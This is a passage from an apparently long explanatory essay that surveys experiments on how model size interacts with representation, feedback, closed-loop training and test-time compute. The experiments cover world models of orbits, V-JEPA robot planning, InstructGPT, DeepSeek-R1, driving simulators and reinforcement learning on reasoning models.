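Results for the board game Othello were less one-sided. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it on small new tasks, it was no more likely to give the same answer for identical boards than a transformer that hadn't been pretrained on games. A different type of network, trained to reconstruct the board from the moves, often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Its internal states apparently held enough information to choose a legal move and not much more. Pretraining on games did help with new questions, though. After the same training to say which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4 percent.

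One reply is that the orbit model was tiny and trained only on coordinates. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that it was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and that a model with a trillion parameters might pass where this one failed. Vafa and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by testing three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received an orbit of 450 points with the force at ten of them, and most of their estimates for the other points were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in their training data. This test covered only five solar systems, the prompt did not reveal that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since. It also doesn't show what a very large network would learn if trained on orbits.

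Changes of design tell us more. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a token of its own, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Even after training, a simple readout of position from the tokens reached an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a blurred map can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. In small experiments on a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues fitted the error of the map as

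1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins cuts the error by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the number of training tokens cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. Making the network wider had little effect. The map stopped improving once each token was represented by about eight numbers. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 helped little and may have done harm.

Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins, had the network predict coordinates directly, and varied how many past positions it received as input. With 100 positions, its internal states encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they encoded the ellipse less well (about 0.9) and the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). Two positions are enough to predict the next one under Newton's laws because they give the planet's location and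 velocity. Restricting the input shifted the network from Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses to Newton's description in terms of force, without adding parameters.

But the Newtonian network predicted less accurately. The network given a longer history fitted the whole ellipse, which made it less sensitive to small errors, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have favored the one with the poorer representation of force. This is the best evidence in these experiments for treating representation and prediction as separate capacities. It is weaker evidence about how to make progress, because the researchers needed to know the law already to choose the right restriction, so Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge applies directly.

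*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) added physics to models of almost constant size. Its orbit models had 108.5 million parameters, or 109.7 million with the largest addition. Some were also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. These models forecast orbits better, even though the part that produced this output was not used in the forecast. In a second experiment, networks received two images of a pendulum and forecast its next 20 seconds. An ordinary predictor was off by about 50 degrees on average, while one that moved the pendulum forward using learned equations of motion was off by about 13. For a pendulum slowed by friction, the error fell from 65 degrees to 2.6. However, the better system was also trained on simulated accelerations that the ordinary one did not receive, and its designers had written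 the general form of the equations.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts a representation of a video scene rather than every pixel, because much of a scene is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. An encoder turns patches of video into lists of numbers, called features. During training, some patches are hidden, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the features that a slowly changing copy of the encoder would assign to them. If the encoder were trained to match its own output, it could make prediction trivially easy by giving every patch the same features. The slow copy is meant to prevent this.

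In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters to estimate how the encoder's features change when a robot arm moves. This second stage used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no rewards and no trials on the robots in the test laboratories.

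To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The system looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to it:

cost of an action = Σ |predicted features after the action − features of the goal picture|

The system tries 800 random actions, generates new ones similar to the best of them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then carries out the chosen action, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again. This feedback makes the system closed-loop in use, although its training was open-loop.

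The researchers compared it with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model that predicts the video itself, after training Cosmos on robot recordings from the same collection. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, 1.3 billion parameters | Cosmos, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
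| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The smaller system won clearly, but not only because of what it predicts. Cosmos is so slow that the researchers let it consider only 80 actions at a time. They also knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. They had developed V-JEPA 2 themselves and tried several camera positions before choosing one. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal.

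V-JEPA 2 also succeeded 80 percent of the time at picking up a cup and placing it, compared with 15 percent for Octo, a robot model trained to imitate more than a million recorded movements. V-JEPA 2 is the larger system, however, as Octo has only about 93 million parameters.

Size also mattered in training the encoder. Assran and colleagues started with a model of 300 million parameters and improved it step by step, measuring its average accuracy on six tests of recognising images and actions. Training on eleven times as many videos added 1.0 point, enlarging the model to 1 billion parameters added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. Using sharper and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points. The extra parameters added more than any other single change but less than half of the total, and the shares might differ if the steps came in another order.

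Good features can also reduce the need for robot data. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's features to a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model's success rate rose by 7.4 percent on a standard set of simulated tasks, and on a real robot it beat the original model with a fifth of the recorded movements. The added encoder increases the parameter count, so the result shows a saving in data but doesn't compare models of equal size.

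Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, used 6,692 hours of data from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 used. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on top of the same frozen encoder, and larger predictors generally did better. On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model lifted an object in 50 percent of trials and the 4-billion one in 30 percent. In pick-and-place from a single goal picture, the larger model succeeded in 27 percent of trials and the smaller in 21 percent. In simulation, only models trained with more than about 10²² operations could push an object towards a target.

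These gains from size depended on the encoder and on the training. Larger predictors improved predictably with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. When a robot had to reach around an obstacle, size helped only erratically if the models had been trained to predict two steps ahead from their own predictions, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion. Zholus and colleagues repeated the last phase of training with ten steps instead of two and with some sharper images, and the benefit of size then followed a regular curve. Longer chains of predictions expose a model to its own errors, much as DAgger exposes an imitator to the results of its own actions. The larger models apparently needed this exposure before their extra capacity helped with planning.

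Zholus and colleagues also fitted the prediction error to training compute:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and for recordings from a real robot its fitted value is 0.218. The fitted constants imply that going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations lowers the error on these recordings by roughly 0.03, while going from 10²² to 10²³ lowers it by only about 0.01 and leaves it very close to E. The models had already gone through the same recordings several times, so the paper concludes that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data "rather than parameters alone".

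### Human preferences and automatic rewards

The best-known case of a small language model outperforming a large one comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with a list of similar questions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 models of several sizes to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. A separate network with 6 billion parameters learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language models to produce answers that this network scored higher.

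Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The preference was stronger when both models had 175 billion parameters, with raters choosing InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, and about 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. The extra training of the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

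However, the small model did not contain more knowledge than the large one. Raters judged whether an answer did what the customer had asked. GPT-3 often failed to do this even though it was capable of it. On some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation, the feedback training lowered scores until the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining back in. The result is strong evidence that feedback can make a model far more useful at constant size, but weak evidence about general intelligence, since much of the gain came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

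Rewarding correct answers had a more striking effect. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, started from a mixture-of-experts base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any token. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem was right or its program passed tests, and also for setting out its reasoning in the required format. This stage used no worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent.

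Training did not change the number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain this gain. But the trained model also wrote far longer answers, and so used more compute on each problem. The figures therefore combine the effects of feedback and test-time compute. They also do not establish whether the rewards added new abilities or only made the model use existing ones more reliably.

DeepSeek then tried two ways of improving a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another copy learned, without rewards, to imitate about 800,000 answers, most of them DeepSeek-R1's solutions to reasoning problems.

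| Test (percent correct) | Own rewards | Imitating DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better on every test. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent on AIME after training on these answers, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. But the answers used in this distillation came from a model about twenty times the size of Qwen that had been trained with rewards to reason, so the small models benefited from both size and feedback. DeepSeek similarly wrote that imitation was economical but that going further might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

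### Driving, robots and code

The mistakes of a model trained to imitate drivers can accumulate, so its error on recorded journeys is a poor predictor of how well it will drive. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which uses the CARLA driving simulator, calls a low error on recordings "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

More information can make a planner that imitates recorded drivers worse. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a drop of nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving performance when a planner received extra data about its own car's motion. In a recording, the best clue to whether a driver is about to brake is often that the car is already slowing down. A network that relies on this clue predicts recorded drivers well but may fail to brake for a pedestrian. *DriveMLP* instead trained a simple planner by reinforcement learning in simulation.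 It reports that this planner handled disturbances to its actions substantially better than leading imitators and learned from less data.

The clearest comparison of size with closed-loop training comes from traffic simulation, where a network has to make cars, cyclists and pedestrians move realistically. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2025) began with a model of 7 million parameters that had learned from recordings, and let it control the traffic. At each step they took the movements the model considered most likely and carried out the one that stayed closest to the recorded path. The simulation therefore drifted slightly from the recording, in ways typical of the model, and the model learned which movement would bring it back. After this training it outperformed a model from the same family with 102 million parameters.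 Neither model used rewards or any human data beyond the recordings. The small model did use extra compute for the second stage, but that alone is unlikely to explain how it outperformed a model almost fifteen times its size.

According to *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), the method works only with a fixed set of movements and assumes that the simulated car stays near the recorded one. That paper instead lets the model drift freely and trains it to return to the recorded future from wherever it ends up. Other researchers send corrections backwards through the simulator, from later moments to earlier decisions. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that information about the future can then leak into those earlier decisions, so that the model learns a shortcut it can't use on the road.

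Developers can add closed-loop training to a finished product. *Lao Siji* (2026) applied it to the network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The network drove through streets that software had reconstructed from recordings. On some drives a teacher supplied a path back to safety, and on others the network received only penalties for coming too close to road edges or other road users. About 20,000 training steps in the final run changed the parameters by 3.9 percent of their original overall magnitude, though a small change in parameters can have a large or small effect on the driving.

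Closed-loop training can also replace human recordings altogether. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by having copies of it drive together in a simulator, for a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. It set new records on three driving benchmarks, including one based on real recorded traffic, without training on any human driving. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Supporters of the scale view can also cite this result, because the simulator used computation to generate a huge amount of driving experience. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* objects that such methods are notoriously hard to tune and that driving learned in simulation often transfers poorly to real roads.

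Realistic simulation is harder for robots that handle objects, so developers have also used real-world trials. The American company Physical Intelligence reported in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that it had improved a robot model by training it on recordings of the robot's own attempts, labelled by how well they went, and on corrections from human operators. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robot's completions per hour more than doubled and its failure rate fell by about half. The corrections are additional human data, so the gain does not come only from the robot's own experience.

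Programming offers an easier closed loop, because a computer can run a program in seconds and report what went wrong. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems. One version could write and run short programs as it reasoned and read the results, while the other could reason only in words. On AIME 2024, the version with programs scored 67 percent after 400 training steps, and the version without them scored 40 percent after 1,080. The gain reflects a better tool as well as a closed loop, because running a program replaces long, error-prone arithmetic. The version with programs had also first learned from examples of reasoning that included code.

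A model may need training to make good use of feedback. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 models three attempts at each problem from programming competitions. After a failed attempt, the model was shown which public tests its program had failed. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that also passed hidden tests. The share of problems solved rose from 27.5 to 40.1 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 10.5 to 16.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The models had the same loop of attempts and test results before and after training, so the improvement came from feedback during training that taught them to use the loop better. When the researchers replaced the test results with those from an unrelated problem, the trained models became worse at repairing their programs, which suggests that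 they had learned to use the results rather than merely try again. Size still mattered, since the smaller model with this training solved far fewer problems than the larger one without it.

### More computation per answer

A developer can also leave a trained model as it is and let it work longer on each problem. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

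1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of finding the answer at least once. A model that succeeds one time in ten thousand has a 0.2 percent chance. Something must also pick out the right answer from the attempts, which is easy when the answer is a program with good tests and hard when it is an essay.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared this use of compute with a larger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. Answering takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. Suppose a large model has M times as many parameters as a small one, and both train on the same number of tokens, D. Over its lifetime in service, the large model then produces T tokens. For the same total compute, the small model can produce k times as many, where

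k = M + 3(M − 1) × D/T

If M is 14 and the large model produces ten times as many tokens in service as it saw in training, k is about 18. If it produces only a tenth as many, k is 404, because the compute saved on training allows much more searching. Extra computation per question is therefore most attractive for a model that will answer few questions.

The experiments gave competition mathematics problems to a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family. The model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched through possible solutions, with a second network scoring each step. On easy and moderately hard problems, it could outperform a model about 14 times its size for the same total compute, particularly when there were few questions. On the hardest problems, it made little progress however long it searched, and a larger model was a better use of the compute.

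Later work with better small models produced wider gaps. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method beat one with 405 billion on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A fair count of a system's size should also include the networks that scored the solutions, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Both papers also used problems whose answers are easy to check and follow from general methods. A model cannot find the year a museum opened by searching through its own answers if its parameters do not hold that fact.

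### Why a win at fixed size does not prove complementarity

Parameter count can't explain these results, but they don't establish that representation, prediction, feedback and closed loops drive progress together. InstructGPT's best-known comparison is between a small model with feedback and a large one without. The two-by-two test of size and feedback also requires a small model without feedback and a large one with it.

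Gehring and colleagues reported all four scores, for a larger and a smaller Llama model with and without feedback training. The training added 12.6 percentage points to the larger model's score and 5.5 to the smaller one's, which looks like size and feedback complementing each other. That pattern disappears when the gains are measured proportionally, at 46 percent for the larger model and 52 percent for the smaller. RoboJEPA comes closer to showing that the benefit of size depends on training, because larger models did not perform reliably better on the obstacle task until the training changed. But the new training also used sharper images, and the experiment did not vary rewards or the closed loop.

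An experiment that improves one capacity also cannot test the strong joint view, which concerns all four. Some results even show large gains without improvements in all four. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both planned in the same kind of closed loop, and neither received rewards or learned from its own actions. V-JEPA 2's better features and faster prediction were enough for a robot to usually succeed at moving a cup, which it never did with Cosmos.

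## Experiments that vary size and another factor together

Measuring an interaction requires all four scores from the two-by-two test, and few researchers set out to publish them. Several experiments still provide enough scores to work out the sign of the interaction, and sometimes its magnitude.

### Network depth and what the network learns

Researchers who train simulated robots by reinforcement learning usually use networks of two to five layers, because deeper ones have brought little benefit. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that the benefit of depth depends on what the network learns to do. Their agents practised reaching goals, such as a spot at the far end of a maze, without demonstrations or rewards. The network received a state and an action from one attempt and had to pick out, from 512 candidates, the state that the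 agent went on to reach. The other candidates came from different attempts. The loss was

loss = −log( exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

Here, s is the state, a is the action, g is the state the agent reached, and gⱼ runs over all the candidates. The score f is high when the network's representation of the state and action is close to its representation of the candidate. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 512, or about 6.2. A network with a low loss can predict where actions lead, so the agent can choose the action with the highest score for its goal.

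The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, reaching a target | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |

With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target. With 16 layers, it walked to it. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault the wall, and performance was still improving at about 1,000 layers.

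Standard methods, which learn to estimate future reward, gained nothing from more than four layers and sometimes got worse. For the humanoid's first task, the interaction between depth and objective is therefore at least 649 − 12.6, or about 636 time steps. The interaction would remain on any scale of measurement, because depth helped with one objective and not with the other. In two humanoid mazes, however, the 64-layer networks trained with the new objective never overtook SAC, a standard method with a small network. Deeper networks also need more compute. Training the humanoid took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with 1.5 hours with 4.

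Parameter count explains little of the difference in performance. In all three environments where the researchers compared depth with width, a network with 4 layers of 2,048 units (about 35 million parameters) did worse than one with 8 layers of 256 units (fewer than 2 million). Kaplan and colleagues had found that the arrangement of parameters hardly mattered in language models, but that result doesn't hold for these agents.

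To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues trained three networks side by side. The first acted in the environment and stored its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that stored experience. When the acting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. When the acting network was shallow and explored little, both learners did about equally badly. A larger network therefore helped only when it had good experience to learn from. This is again a positive interaction, whatever scale is used to measure performance.

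Neither learner acted for itself, so this experiment tests the quality of the experience, not whether a learner needs its own closed loop. A separate comparison, in which the same method learned from fixed recordings, tests the loop more directly. There, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three tasks and slightly improved it in the third. But the recordings came from a different set of tasks, so this comparison changed both the tasks and the loop.

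### Transformers and training compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to carry everything it will need in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can refer back to any earlier token in its input. This difference in how the two designs represent text is worth more when there is more compute, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million parameters, and fitted the loss as

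L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute and 1.9 nats is the loss that they assume no model can avoid. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. These constants give all four losses of a two-by-two test:

| Training compute | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 5.26 | 4.70 |
| 10¹⁷ operations | 4.78 | 4.16 |
| Gain from ten times the compute | 0.48 | 0.54 |

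The interaction is 0.54 − 0.48, or about 0.06 nats. It is also positive in proportional terms, since ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the transformer's avoidable loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's. A small difference of this kind grows into a large saving. At a high loss the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same result, and at a lower one 29 times less. (An earlier version of this experiment was apparently the source of the 6.3-fold and 26-fold figures that Epoch AI cited.)

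Most other improvements did not behave this way. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from the transformer, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Those refinements therefore save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The improvements also overlapped, since multiplying their separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. By that measure, better methods partly substitute for one another, even though one of them complements compute.

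Extending the fitted curves to 2023 budgets, around 10²² operations, gives a total saving of 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer. This estimate is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would be 485-fold, and if it were a quarter larger, 35,860-fold, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Engineers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs at scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical comparison of published models, estimated the transformer's saving at roughly sevenfold, but noted that this would be too low if the design also made extra compute more productive.

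Josephson (2025), in the Epoch AI guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, divides algorithmic advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help small models and continue to help, perhaps increasingly, as models grow. Compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even harm them. Josephson's team tested several advances on a language model with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent ones together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. The essay estimates a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale for the transformer, its main example of a compute-dependent advance. It concludes that hardware and algorithms are complements.

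The distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent advances helps in deciding what a small laboratory can discover, but it doesn't match the distinction between additive and complementary factors. An advance whose benefit accelerates with scale interacts with compute, yet it still counts as compute-independent if it also helps small models. The transformer would count as compute-independent because of its 7.9-fold saving at small scale. The team also tested only one model size and sorted the advances partly by reading the literature, so its experiments can't measure how an advance interacts with scale.

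### Habits that rewards can strengthen

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same feedback. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters, with 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

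The models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30. If s is the starting score, the interaction between the choice of model and the training is

(60 − s) − (30 − s) = 30 points

The starting score cancels out. The models were about equal before training and far apart afterwards, so the interaction would remain on any scoring scale.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does in successful attempts, so it had less to strengthen in Llama. Because the two models also differ in many other ways, the researchers tested these habits directly by first training Llama on a small set of examples that displayed them. After the same reinforcement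 learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones. Examples of equal length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, and left Llama at 30 to 35 percent.

A further experiment continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Similar text with few of the habits brought little improvement. This is good evidence that what a model learns by predicting text determines how much it can gain from rewards. The interaction for the altered Llama may be smaller than 30 points, though, because the examples could have raised its score before reinforcement learning. If they raised it by 10 points, the interaction would be 20.

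Size only partly explained the habits. Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the 3-billion-parameter Llama but less often than the small Qwen, and it still rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues did not train the 70-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, so they can't say how much it would have improved. Scale also played an indirect role, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the mathematical text.

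*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), another study of Countdown, found the opposite effect of size. It taught two Llama models to backtrack by training them on examples. Accuracy rose by about 40 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model and by a little over 30 percent for the 3-billion one, so the interaction between size and this training was negative. After training, the larger model was also less accurate overall than the smaller one, because it calculated more accurately but kept missing the target. The paper calls this result strange, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

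### New abilities or greater reliability

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does, then perhaps it adds no abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the score measures reliability. With hundreds, it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on similar problems:

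| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, training with rewards raised the score by 18.1 points with one attempt but lowered it by 5.2 points with 256. The interaction between training and the number of attempts is −5.2 − 18.1 = −23.3 points, so training and repeated sampling substitute for each other. Rescaling the scores would not change this conclusion, because the effect of training changes sign.

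The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the trained version of one model eventually solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four others. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success, because when the researchers read the answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts.

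Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of current reward-trained models stays within the limits of their base models. Their test can't quite establish this, because it measures only what a model can solve within a given number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving it within 256. If training raised that success rate to one in ten, the test would almost always record a new ability, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. With unlimited attempts, even random typing would solve every problem. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

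A more reliable model can also complete tasks that were previously out of reach. If a task takes ten steps and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes about one attempt in a thousand. At 90 percent per step, it finishes about one in three.

Later work has found both gains and losses when models are given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, in which the choice or order of problems changes as the model learns, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and saw both outcomes. On mathematics tests, the trained model usually solved more problems than the base model in one attempt but fewer in 1,024. On BoxNet, a task at which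 the base model rarely succeeded, training raised the score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34.0 to 51.0 percent with 1,024. The gain with 1,024 attempts was 10.9 points larger than the gain with one (17.0 − 6.1), but in log-odds it was 0.32 smaller (0.70 − 1.02). Unlike in the earlier result, the sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

They also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the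 base model uses 2 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues explain how a model could solve more problems without acquiring any new strategy. In their mathematical model, training keeps only the strategies that work best on the training problems and preserves their relative frequencies. Suppose a base model uses strategy A 60 percent of the time, B 38 percent and C 2 percent, and only C solves a new problem. If B and C tie for best on the training problems, training drops A, C's share rises to 2/(38 + 2), or 5 percent, and the chance of solving the new problem within 64 attempts rises from 73 to 96 percent. If A and B tie for best instead, training drops C and the model can no longer solve the new problem.

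On this evidence, a short period of reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable. It extends what the model can do within a fixed budget mainly where success was initially rare. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more. Their models received a verdict on each finished answer but had no chance to act on it, so the experiment provides little evidence about feedback inside a closed loop.

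### Model size and the amount of reinforcement learning

Those experiments used far less reinforcement learning than leading developers do. OpenAI alone increased this kind of compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time on finding out how performance grows with such training, and combined the best methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. For a given model and set of problems, this formula fits the share of new problems solved:

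R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling it approaches, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. When B is 2, close to its value for the paper's recipe, doubling compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50 to 80 percent, and doubling it again raises that share to 94 percent. Curves fitted to the first half of a run closely predicted the second half.

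They applied the recipe to a model with 8 billion parameters and to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. Scout surpassed the smaller model's results using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Size helped, but without the starting scores, the ceilings don't show whether the larger model gained more from reinforcement learning. The two models also differ in design and pretraining.

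The effect of one method also depended on which others were in use. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers added it to an early version of the recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the small model, apparently because the other improvements already provided the same benefit. The higher precision still helped Scout, however, so a developer who tested the finished recipe only on the small model might have dropped a method that improved the larger one.

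Work from 2026 varies model size or pretraining more systematically. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gave small models different amounts of pretraining, then different amounts of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted scores after a large amount of reinforcement learning more accurately than scores before it. For models with 20 million parameters, pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling on their scores. This suggests that rewards bring out differences that prediction has already created. But a closer correlation doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain, and loss might predict the later scores better only because they are less noisy.

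*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows as a power of the compute available for reinforcement learning, so a bigger compute budget calls for a bigger model. As with the pretraining formula, an additive law with diminishing returns could lead to the same conclusion without any complementarity.

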